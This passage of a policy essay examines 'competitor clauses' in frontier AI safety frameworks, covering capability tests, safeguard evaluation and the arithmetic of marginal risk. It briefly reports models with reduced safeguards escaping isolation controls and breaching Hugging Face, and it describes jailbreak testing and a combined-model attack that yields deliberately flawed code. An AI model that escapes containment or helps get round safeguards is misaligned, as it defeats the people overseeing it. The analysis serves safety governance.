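Wallace and colleagues admit that the comparison underestimates the rivals' worst-case abilities. OpenAI retrained its own model but none of the rivals' models, because it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. To guess what DeepSeek's model could do with a browsing tool, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on that model.

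Most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, which suited OpenAI's purpose because a rival's model that still beat it was more capable. The opposite imbalance would be a serious problem under a competitor clause, because a company that tested a rival's model thoroughly and its own lightly could make the two look equally dangerous when its own was more dangerous. Unequal elicitation can happen without bad intent, as the gaps in Anthropic's early tests of its own models show.

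Even a perfectly fair comparison would not have settled whether any of the three rivals had crossed a threshold. OpenAI could infer something about gpt-oss from o3 because it had already assessed o3 against the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight releases, each adding only a little, could raise capabilities to High or Critical. Comparing each model only with the previous one would not reveal this.

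### Government tests and the problem of ten runs

Outside evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving several developers' models the same test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

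Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models, even though Anthropic's succeeded six times and the rival's three. Fisher's exact test checks whether such a gap could easily be luck. If the models were equally able, any nine of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In 62,120 of them, the split between the models is at least as uneven as six to three, in one direction or the other. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, which means that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

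The result does not show that the models are equal, either. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 in Mythos Preview's. With few enough runs, almost any two models will show no significant difference, so such a result is weak support for a company that might want to invoke a competitor clause by claiming that a rival's model is comparable to its own. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need nearly 50 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

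Other results from AISI complicate the ranking further. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in the institute's earlier tests, Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI had since received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, so a finding about a rival's model would need to specify which version it covers. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This is some further evidence in its favour.

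The order was reversed on shorter tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level tasks, perhaps with a different selection of tasks. The 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point difference between the two models.

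Scores also depend on the test conditions. For its shorter tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, and that recent models benefit most from a higher one. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so tests this easy can no longer show which of the strongest models is more capable.

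All of this concerns which model is better, but the clause depends on whether the rival's model has crossed a threshold. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the tests had no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. To reach OpenAI's High level on the route that covers whole operations, a model must succeed against reasonably hardened targets, which ten successes out of ten on "The Last Ones" would not establish.

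### Later results

In July 2026 AISI compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models with those of the most advanced models. It found a smaller gap than in its 2025 tests, when open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. This matters for competitor clauses because a rival's weak protection is easiest to show when its model is open-weight. But AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A company would have to test a particular open-weight model to find out whether it had caught up, because the average lag would not show this.

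Private evaluators do not always agree with developers. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical partly because the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. Irregular, a private evaluator, also found a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

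The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and tools were probably different and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Still, a competitor could cite OpenAI's finding if it wanted to treat Astra as Critical, or Irregular's if it wanted to be careful. Because overrating a rival's model is more dangerous than underrating it, a company considering lowering its own safeguards should give more weight to Irregular's result unless it can reproduce OpenAI's.

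## Judging whether the rival's safeguards are weaker

After finding that a rival's model was dangerous enough, OpenAI would have to find that the rival lacked safeguards "comparable" to those OpenAI has promised. At this step, the dangerous mistake is to underrate the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI noticed only half of the rival's protection and lowered its own to just above that level, its model would become the easiest dangerous model to misuse.

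Limited access makes this mistake likely. A company that tests a rival through the public interface may well underrate its safeguards as well as its abilities, because the tester meets only some of the safeguards. Here, though, the error gives the company a reason to lower its own protection. Williams and colleagues add that bias can push in the same direction, since companies may overestimate their own protection or underestimate a competitor's. (A tester who gives up after a few refusals makes the opposite mistake and thinks the rival better protected than it is. That may cost the tester's employer money, but it doesn't make anyone less safe.)

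### What an outsider can see

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides safeguards against misuse into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access to a model from getting harmful help from it. Access safeguards stop dangerous people from using the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time. AISI leaves protection against model theft for separate treatment. Ordinary customers mostly encounter the system safeguards.

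| Safeguard | What a customer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | How often the model declines a sample of requests | How it responds to requests outside the sample |
| Classifiers | That something blocked a request or an answer | What the classifier looks for, and what it flags without blocking |
| Vetting of users | What the sign-up process asks for | How carefully anyone checks the answers, and whom they turn away |
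| Account monitoring | Almost nothing, unless the company bans the customer | What triggers a review or a ban |
| Staff response | Sometimes, that an old weakness has gone | How fast staff act, and when they call the police |
| Security of the weights | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Much of the protection can come from safeguards that outsiders can't see. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses refusals and classifiers but also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and reports the worst to the authorities. It pays people who report weaknesses and updates its models every 24 hours to fix them. An outsider who spent an afternoon sampling refusals would learn very little about the bans, the reports or the speed of the fixes.

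Published documents provide only a little of this information. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' disclosures in late 2025 and found that Anthropic described its measures as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols, and that OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind named the levels of security it aimed for but not the measures that would reach them. The institute found no safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. However, a company can protect a model without publishing a framework, and it may have good reasons not to disclose its safeguards. Williams and colleagues mention competition, security and confidentiality.

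*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Careful scoring like this helps show what companies have committed to, but it can't settle whether a rival's safeguards are weaker, because a company can have a vague policy and excellent classifiers, or the reverse.

### What "comparable" could mean

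OpenAI uses the word "comparable", Anthropic's October 2024 clause used "equivalent", and Google DeepMind refers to "similar levels of protection". None of these companies defines its term. OpenAI requires its own models' safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but that is a judgement rather than a scale it could also use to rate a rival's safeguards.

Whether a rival's safeguards count as comparable can depend on what "comparable" means. Suppose a rival runs no classifiers but sells its model only to two hundred carefully vetted laboratories. The rival fails if "comparable" means having the same kinds of measures, but may well pass if it means leaving about the same amount of risk. Williams and colleagues point out that developers can implement safety techniques differently and still achieve equivalent outcomes, which favours the second reading. That reading is harder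 to apply, because a company has to measure outcomes instead of checking which measures are in place.

For example, suppose a malicious novice needs 100 hours to get a useful set of answers past OpenAI's classifiers, but only 20 hours to get them past the rival's. The rival also bans the novice eight times along the way, and each new account takes another 10 hours because of the identity checks. The total is again 100 hours (20 + 8 × 10).

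A tester who left out the bans would report the rival's protection as 20 hours, five times weaker than OpenAI's 100. If OpenAI then cut its own protection to 40 hours, its model would become the easier target, because the rival's protection is actually 100 hours. OpenAI would still believe that it had kept its promise to stay more protective, because 40 hours is more than the reported 20.

Safeguards can also work well against one threat and badly against another. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued in August 2025 that companies' safeguards against misuse through their interfaces might be fine, but that the companies did not seem to be planning seriously against theft of the weights. Classifiers and bans may stop a lone novice, but they do nothing against a state that has stolen the weights and runs the model on its own computers. If one company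 has better classifiers and another has better security, neither is simply "more protective". The comparison depends on which attackers OpenAI has in mind, and its clause does not require it to name them.

Safeguards also vary in strength by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking a model, or getting past its safeguards, took hours for biological misuse but minutes for other harmful content. A company that found a rival's safeguards against fraud weak, for example, would have learned little about its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's clause allows for this difference because it permits an adjustment only in the capability area concerned.

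### How safeguards can be scored

AISI recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and justifies why all this is enough. AISI also wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess it. A competitor could carry out the first step for a rival's model, but not the second, because it doesn't have the list of safeguards. AISI accepts that developers need not show commercially sensitive details to everyone involved, and they would presumably be least willing to show them to a competitor.

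Clymer and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to serious harm. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. The developer records how much each member gets in a given time and grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some of them separately. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score, but doesn't ban them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

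The developer then estimates the risk without the model, with an unprotected model, and with the protected one. These estimates depend on how long novices would need to succeed and how many would be willing to spend that long. The developer uses them to calculate the protected model's marginal risk. If safeguards add a hundred hours and hardly any would-be attackers would keep trying that long, the added risk may be small even though the safeguards are imperfect.

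A competitor would struggle to do this for a closed model because it has no unprotected version to grade the answers against and doesn't know which bans to count. Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to err towards understating how well its safeguards work, for instance by using a red team more competent than the typical novice. The same caution applied to a rival would again overstate the risk, so a company assessing a rival needs an upper bound on the rival's protection.

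The best evidence for such a figure would be a case in which someone with a novice's skill and budget got seriously dangerous help from the live product with every safeguard running. Tests of single components can't show this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that testing controls one at a time helps to locate weaknesses, while testing them together shows more clearly how the whole system behaves in realistic use.

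A single successful jailbreak does little to show that a rival's safeguards are weaker. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, every system that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. AISI also found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that breaks a rival's safeguards should therefore assume that its own can probably be broken too. To show that the rival's are weaker, it needs to compare how much effort it takes to break each.

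That effort can change quickly. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, though researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A finding that a rival's safeguards are weak may be out of date before the company finishes acting on it.

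*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the closest thing so far to a common measure of safeguards. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and related threats. It estimated what an attacker using its tools would need to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack, while those from xAI and Google did not.

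The leaderboard is good evidence that safeguards differ a great deal, and it comes from an organization with no competing product. But it measures only part of what OpenAI would need to know. FAR.AI describes safeguards as refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, and its price is the cost of finding an attack. This leaves out both the cost of carrying out a long project while staff look for suspicious accounts and the risk that someone steals the weights. FAR.AI calls the result a floor and warns that passing does not certify a model as secure.

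GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* confirms that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. GovAI proposes shared benchmarks that also measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. It also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for filters, access controls and monitoring into one rating against a given type of attacker. Safeguards could then at least be called comparable if they had the same rating. These levels are still a proposal, and in October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still described best practice as something to develop with industry, which might later inform formal standards.

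### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned by testing each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. This rare cooperation between competitors raises the question of whether such an exercise could support a finding under a competitor clause.

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through the public developer interface, not through the ChatGPT or Claude products. Each also relaxed some of its models' external safety filters so that they would not interrupt the other's tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) add in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and that it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model did not work well with Anthropic's tools.

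Anthropic tested four OpenAI models alongside two of its own, largely with an automated agent that held thousands of simulated conversations. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, often with little persuasion. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at protecting secret instructions from users who tried to extract them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but in one jailbreak scenario Claude did about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automated grader.

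None of this verified the safeguards that customers or attackers would meet. The companies wanted to know how the models themselves tend to behave, so they were right to switch off filters that interfered. To check deployed safeguards, they would have had to leave every filter on, test the finished products, and tell each other about the measures that testing can't reveal. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that external safeguards they did not test might block many of the kinds of misuse they observed.

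The errors could also make safeguards look either weaker or stronger than they were. Relaxing the filters made each company look less protected than it was. But one of OpenAI's tests may have made Claude look safer than it was, because it replayed conversations that OpenAI's testers had designed to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI noted that other models might have different weaknesses. Both companies declined to claim that the comparison was precise.

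Both companies also had a competitor clause in force that summer. OpenAI had relaxed filters to help Anthropic with its tests. If Anthropic had treated GPT-4.1's permissiveness as proof that OpenAI lacked "equivalent" safeguards, it would have counted those relaxed filters against OpenAI.

### The clear case and the hard case

Most of these difficulties disappear with an open-weight model. The developer cannot ban people who run the model on their own computers, classifiers on the developer's website don't protect downloaded copies, and securing the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them. Users can also train away the model's refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still protect downloaded copies, but an outsider can test this safeguard by training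 the model further. If the resulting model is still dangerous, OpenAI could be confident that the rival lacked comparable safeguards without asking the rival.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but perhaps not by enough to matter here. In July 2026, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenAI has treated its models as High in biology since the summer of 2025. If open-weight models lag by a similar amount in biology, some may have reached that level by the spring of 2026. This is a guess, since AISI measured only cyber skills and OpenAI first applied the High label as a precaution. Still, the most likely first use of a competitor clause is probably against an open-weight model.

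A closed model's safeguards are hard to judge when its developer discloses little and restricts who can use it. AISI normally gets access to leading models before release, under voluntary agreements. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, according to an AISI letter from September 2026, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. If a government testing body can't test which requests a model refuses, a competitor probably can't either.

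Restricting access is itself a safeguard, which makes a rival's safeguards even harder to judge. GovAI recommends judging each major version of a product separately, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It also supports programmes that give vetted scientists a less restricted model, with extra oversight to compensate. If one of those scientists told a competitor that the model answers almost anything, the competitor might conclude that the rival had hardly any safeguards, when the rival had restricted who could use that version.

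## Judging whether lower safeguards would add risk

Suppose OpenAI has correctly found that a rival's model has High capability in biology and that the rival protects it badly. OpenAI must still judge whether lowering its own safeguards would "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Full access to the rival's model would not settle this, because much of the answer depends on who outside the two companies wants to misuse a model, which model they choose, and what they do when it refuses.

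### Why a company might be right to lower its safeguards

If a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can use an equally capable model without safeguards, a refusal from OpenAI's model only sends the terrorist to that one. The attack still goes ahead, and OpenAI has spent money on a safeguard that probably turned away some honest biologists. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, writing that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Google DeepMind writes in its framework that the social value of certain mitigations is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied".

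Strict safeguards might increase the risk. If they make a model slow, expensive or quick to refuse, customers may leave for the less careful developer, giving it more money to build its next model. Some misusers would leave too, avoiding the account monitoring they might have run into at OpenAI for a rival that may have none.

Caution has competitive disadvantages. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that its pause in training and evaluation that September came "at a real competitive cost". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Both companies accepted these disadvantages, though, and Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff.

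*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that open-weight models could soon cross critical thresholds, so the dangerous rival release that companies fear may be close.

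The argument that lower safeguards would add little risk because a rival's model is already available is good if attackers would switch to that model and succeed with it. A company has to show that most attackers would do both.

### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for lower safeguards to leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Bad actors must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They call the first two conditions "questionable" and think it likely that using both models would bring some benefit.

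Attackers may not know which model is dangerous. Information about its abilities may not be public, and people may start with the product they have heard of. Someone could already be trying OpenAI's model, getting refusals and giving up. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards, this person would get help without ever learning of the rival's model.

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes under the clause, and attackers could infer from this that a dangerous and badly protected model is available elsewhere. OpenAI need not name the rival, but readers could probably guess which one it is. Attackers would also learn that OpenAI's own model had become easier to misuse.

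It is easier to switch between two chatbots than from a chatbot to an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This complicates a competitor clause, because weak safeguards are easiest to prove when the rival's model is open-weight, but the novices that OpenAI's High threshold is meant to cover may be unable to run such a model.

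That obstacle may not last long. Once someone has removed a model's safeguards, the modified copy can reach many users, and some companies host open-weight models for customers who don't want to run them themselves. OpenAI would need to find out whether a novice could in practice access an unprotected copy that someone else runs.

The concern about using both models comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). A harmful task often has a hard part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly malicious. An attacker can get the hard part done by a strong, well-protected model and the easy part by a weaker model that rarely refuses.

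Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 programming questions, each paired with a flaw. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused and never succeeded. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. When Claude wrote the code without the flaw and Llama then added it, the success rate was 43%. Giving both parts of the task to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining the two models. The models are long out of date, GPT-4 judged the results, and the questions were AI-generated, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the increase.

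This result shows that two models together can be more dangerous than either alone. But Claude's safeguards were in place throughout and did not stop the attacker, which somewhat supports the companies' view that strict refusals achieve less than they seem to. Jones and colleagues did not measure the effect of lowering the stronger model's safeguards, which a competitor clause would allow.

Jones and colleagues did not set out to pair two models of similar ability, which is the situation the clause assumes. Their results suggest that the gain from combining such models would be hard to predict. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. Mistral 7B started from almost the same rate but rose to 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to test its model together with the rival's. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep running such tests for as long as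 a model is deployed, because any new release by someone else could create a dangerous combination.

### How the answer depends on who would switch

An example with invented numbers shows what a company would need to know. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model for the same purpose. A share *a* of them uses the rival's model and succeeds 1% of the time. The rest use OpenAI's model and succeed 0.1% of the time with full safeguards, or 0.8% with lowered ones. Even with lowered safeguards, OpenAI would still be keeping its promise to be more protective than the rival, since 0.8% is less than 1%.

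The expected number of successes is 10*a* + (1 − *a*) with full safeguards and 10*a* + 8(1 − *a*) with lowered ones.

| Share using the rival's model (*a*) | Successes, full safeguards | Successes, lowered safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 9.0 | 64% |
| 70% | 7.3 | 9.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 9.1 | 9.8 | 8% |
| 95% | 9.55 | 9.9 | under 4% |

Lowering OpenAI's safeguards makes little difference to risk if 95% of misusers already use the rival's model, but raises it by 29% if only 70% do. A company that set its limit at a 5% increase in risk would have to show that more than 93% of misusers use the rival's model.

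That share is very hard to estimate. OpenAI can count the people it refuses or bans, but it can't see where they go next. A rival with a closed model may know how many misusers it has caught but has little reason to tell OpenAI. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use downloaded copies, so even its full cooperation wouldn't help much. The share surely also differs between attackers. For example, nearly every well-funded group might use the open-weight model, while most novices might not.

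The example also leaves out changes in behaviour. Lower safeguards could draw misusers back to OpenAI from the rival. If the rival's share fell from 95% to 70%, expected successes would fall slightly, from 9.55 to 9.4, because OpenAI's lowered safeguards are still a little better than the rival's. This is about the best case for the clause. But lower safeguards on a famous product could also tempt people who would otherwise not have tried. If 100 more people tried and 0.8% of them succeeded, the expected total would rise from 9.4 to 10.2.

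OpenAI would also have to decide how far to lower its safeguards. If it weakened them only enough to let 0.2% of misusers succeed, the total with *a* at 70% would rise from 7.3 to 7.6, an increase of about 4%. Finding that a small reduction is nearly harmless would not justify the full reduction.

### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker needs only one dangerous model, so a second may add little to the risk of an attack. Accidents happen to people who aren't looking for a dangerous model, so how often they happen depends on how many people use poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a model that harms a user's mental health, assists a suicide attempt or gives bad medical advice.

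Suppose a rival has 10 million users and one serious accident a year for every 100,000 of them, or 100 a year. Suppose also that OpenAI has 100 million users and one serious accident a year for every million, which is also 100 a year. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to the rival's standard, it would have 1,000 accidents a year, and the rival would still have 100.

Most accidents of this kind fall outside OpenAI's clause, which covers only severe harm in the framework's three areas. An accident could still be severe enough to count, for instance if a model working on its own damaged many companies' computer systems at once.

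The clause applies more directly to loss of control. OpenAI's framework includes safeguards against a misaligned model, which might cause harm on its own initiative. These safeguards include restricting the model's permissions and overseeing its actions. Section 4.3 does not separate them from safeguards against malicious users, so OpenAI could apparently lower both. But a rival's poor oversight of its own model does not help keep OpenAI's model under control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back.

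The Hugging Face breach is an example of the risk from lower safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved were running with reduced safeguards and got past the controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for testing, not to match a competitor, but the breach would have been just as harmful if every rival had been equally careless.

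Williams and colleagues use the example of a model with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. If a second model carries an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. A competitor clause changes the safeguards on a model that would exist anyway, so the added risk also depends on how risky the second model would be under full safeguards. If full safeguards keep its risk to 0.2%, the combined risk is about 1.2%. Lowering them until the second model also carries a 1% risk raises the combined risk by about two thirds.

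The chances are probably not independent. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that developers use similar technology, so the same hidden flaw could affect all their models. If the two 1% risks always occurred together, the second model would add no risk. Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control, which would increase the total risk. The true figure could be below or above 1.99%.

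A commenter on the essay gives an extreme example in which a small marginal risk is not reassuring. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers, so the third adds about three percentage points. That developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but only because the other two already make catastrophe very likely.

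Courts do not always accept this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each mine liable for failing to protect the worker.

### How small increases accumulate

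Even if a company judged every increase in risk correctly, many small ones could add up to a large one. Ten successive increases of 3% raise the total risk by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A company reviewing the tenth would see only a 3% increase, because its baseline would already include the first nine. If rivals reduce their own safeguards in response, the increases come faster.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with competitor clauses, calls this "risk creep". *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a company can make its marginal risk look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A company with a 5% limit could not raise risk by 34% at once, but could do so in ten steps of 3%. The essay adds that the number of developers also matters, because if ten companies each add 1% in a month, risk grows by about 10% that month.

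A fixed baseline would show how the increases in risk accumulate. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Measured from 2023, the risk after the tenth step in the example would be 34% higher.

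*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that total risk could rise undetected when baselines shift. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns of "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks" when companies compare new models with earlier AI.

Risk does not necessarily accumulate, because better vaccines, screening of DNA orders or more secure software could lower it while weaker safeguards raise it. The Frontier Model Forum also reasonably objects to fixed baselines because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company could address both concerns by reporting two figures, the change in risk since its last decision and the change since a fixed date.

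### What counts as "meaningful"

Even with a good estimate of the added risk, a checker would need a limit to compare it with. OpenAI's clause forbids a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's October 2024 clause relied on the increase being "small". Neither company gave a number or said whether it meant a relative or an absolute increase.

In the switching example with *a* at 70%, a company could describe the same change as 29% more successes or as a rise of 0.21 percentage points in the share of misusers who succeed. If each success led to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, the 2.1 extra successes could mean thousands of deaths, even though the second description makes the increase sound small.

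The problem is wider than competitor clauses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers can often base probabilities on records of component failures, while AI developers rely more on qualitative judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades many of its claims with words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". Such wording may be more honest than made-up percentages, but it makes it hard to show that a company has exceeded its limit.

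A company that compares its models with those of other companies can also adopt their idea of acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft's comparison with existing tools for this reason.

The European transport principle GAMAB also uses a comparison, but its limit is stricter because it allows not even a small increase in danger over the state of the art. France applies its own version, GAME, to urban guided transport. STRMTG, the French government's technical service for such systems, explains it in the guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Its newer guide, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), covers automated road transport.

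The French rule also involves people other than the operator. An earlier STRMTG guide describes a case where an outside body evaluates the method used to demonstrate safety and state inspectors must formally approve it.

A similar rule for AI would need to specify which system to compare against. If OpenAI had to match its current protection, it could not lower its safeguards in the switching example, since the expected number of successes rises in every row of the table. If it only had to match the rival's model, the lowered safeguards would pass, because 0.8% of misusers succeed against them and 1% succeed against the rival's. The transport principle avoids this loophole by using the state of the art as its reference rather than the least safe system in service.

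## Why it matters that the company judges its own case

The French transport rule requires an operator to convince someone else that a new system is safe enough, whereas under section 4.3 OpenAI has to convince only itself. The objection to this combines four claims, which aren't equally strong: that the company gains from one answer, that outsiders lack the evidence to contradict it, that nobody has to undo a mistake, and that another company can then rely on its finding.

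### The company gains from one answer

A finding that a rival meets the conditions would save OpenAI money and time, while the opposite finding would change nothing.

The best evidence that such incentives affect people inside a company comes from Anthropic. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under a competitor clause, the pressure would be to declare that a rival's systems have those capabilities. Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, so his account is evidence that the pressure existed but not that it led to bad findings.

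The incentive can affect the finding even if nobody lies. Staff choose which rival to examine, which tests to run and when to stop. They may feel that the matter is settled if an early test suggests that the rival's safeguards are weak, but reasonably want to try another if it suggests that they are good.

The CEO has the final say and also answers for revenue. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) add in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the CEO co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions. That would leave very little separation between making the decisions and overseeing them, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, so it may be out of date.

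A company also has reasons to say that no rival has released a comparably dangerous model. If it said one had, it would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its own safeguards, and some customers would dislike that. The conflict of interest is real, but its strength depends on how much the safeguards cost.

### Outsiders lack the evidence to contradict it

The only claim OpenAI has promised to support with evidence is that it remains more protective than the rival. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison found that OpenAI also had no written requirement to notify any external body if one of its own models exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it would share information with government authorities when a model reached one of its critical capability levels, and Anthropic said it would tell the US government if a model needed more than its second level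 of protection. Z.ai had not published a safety framework but had a written policy of notifying a regulator. None of these commitments covers a finding about another company's model.

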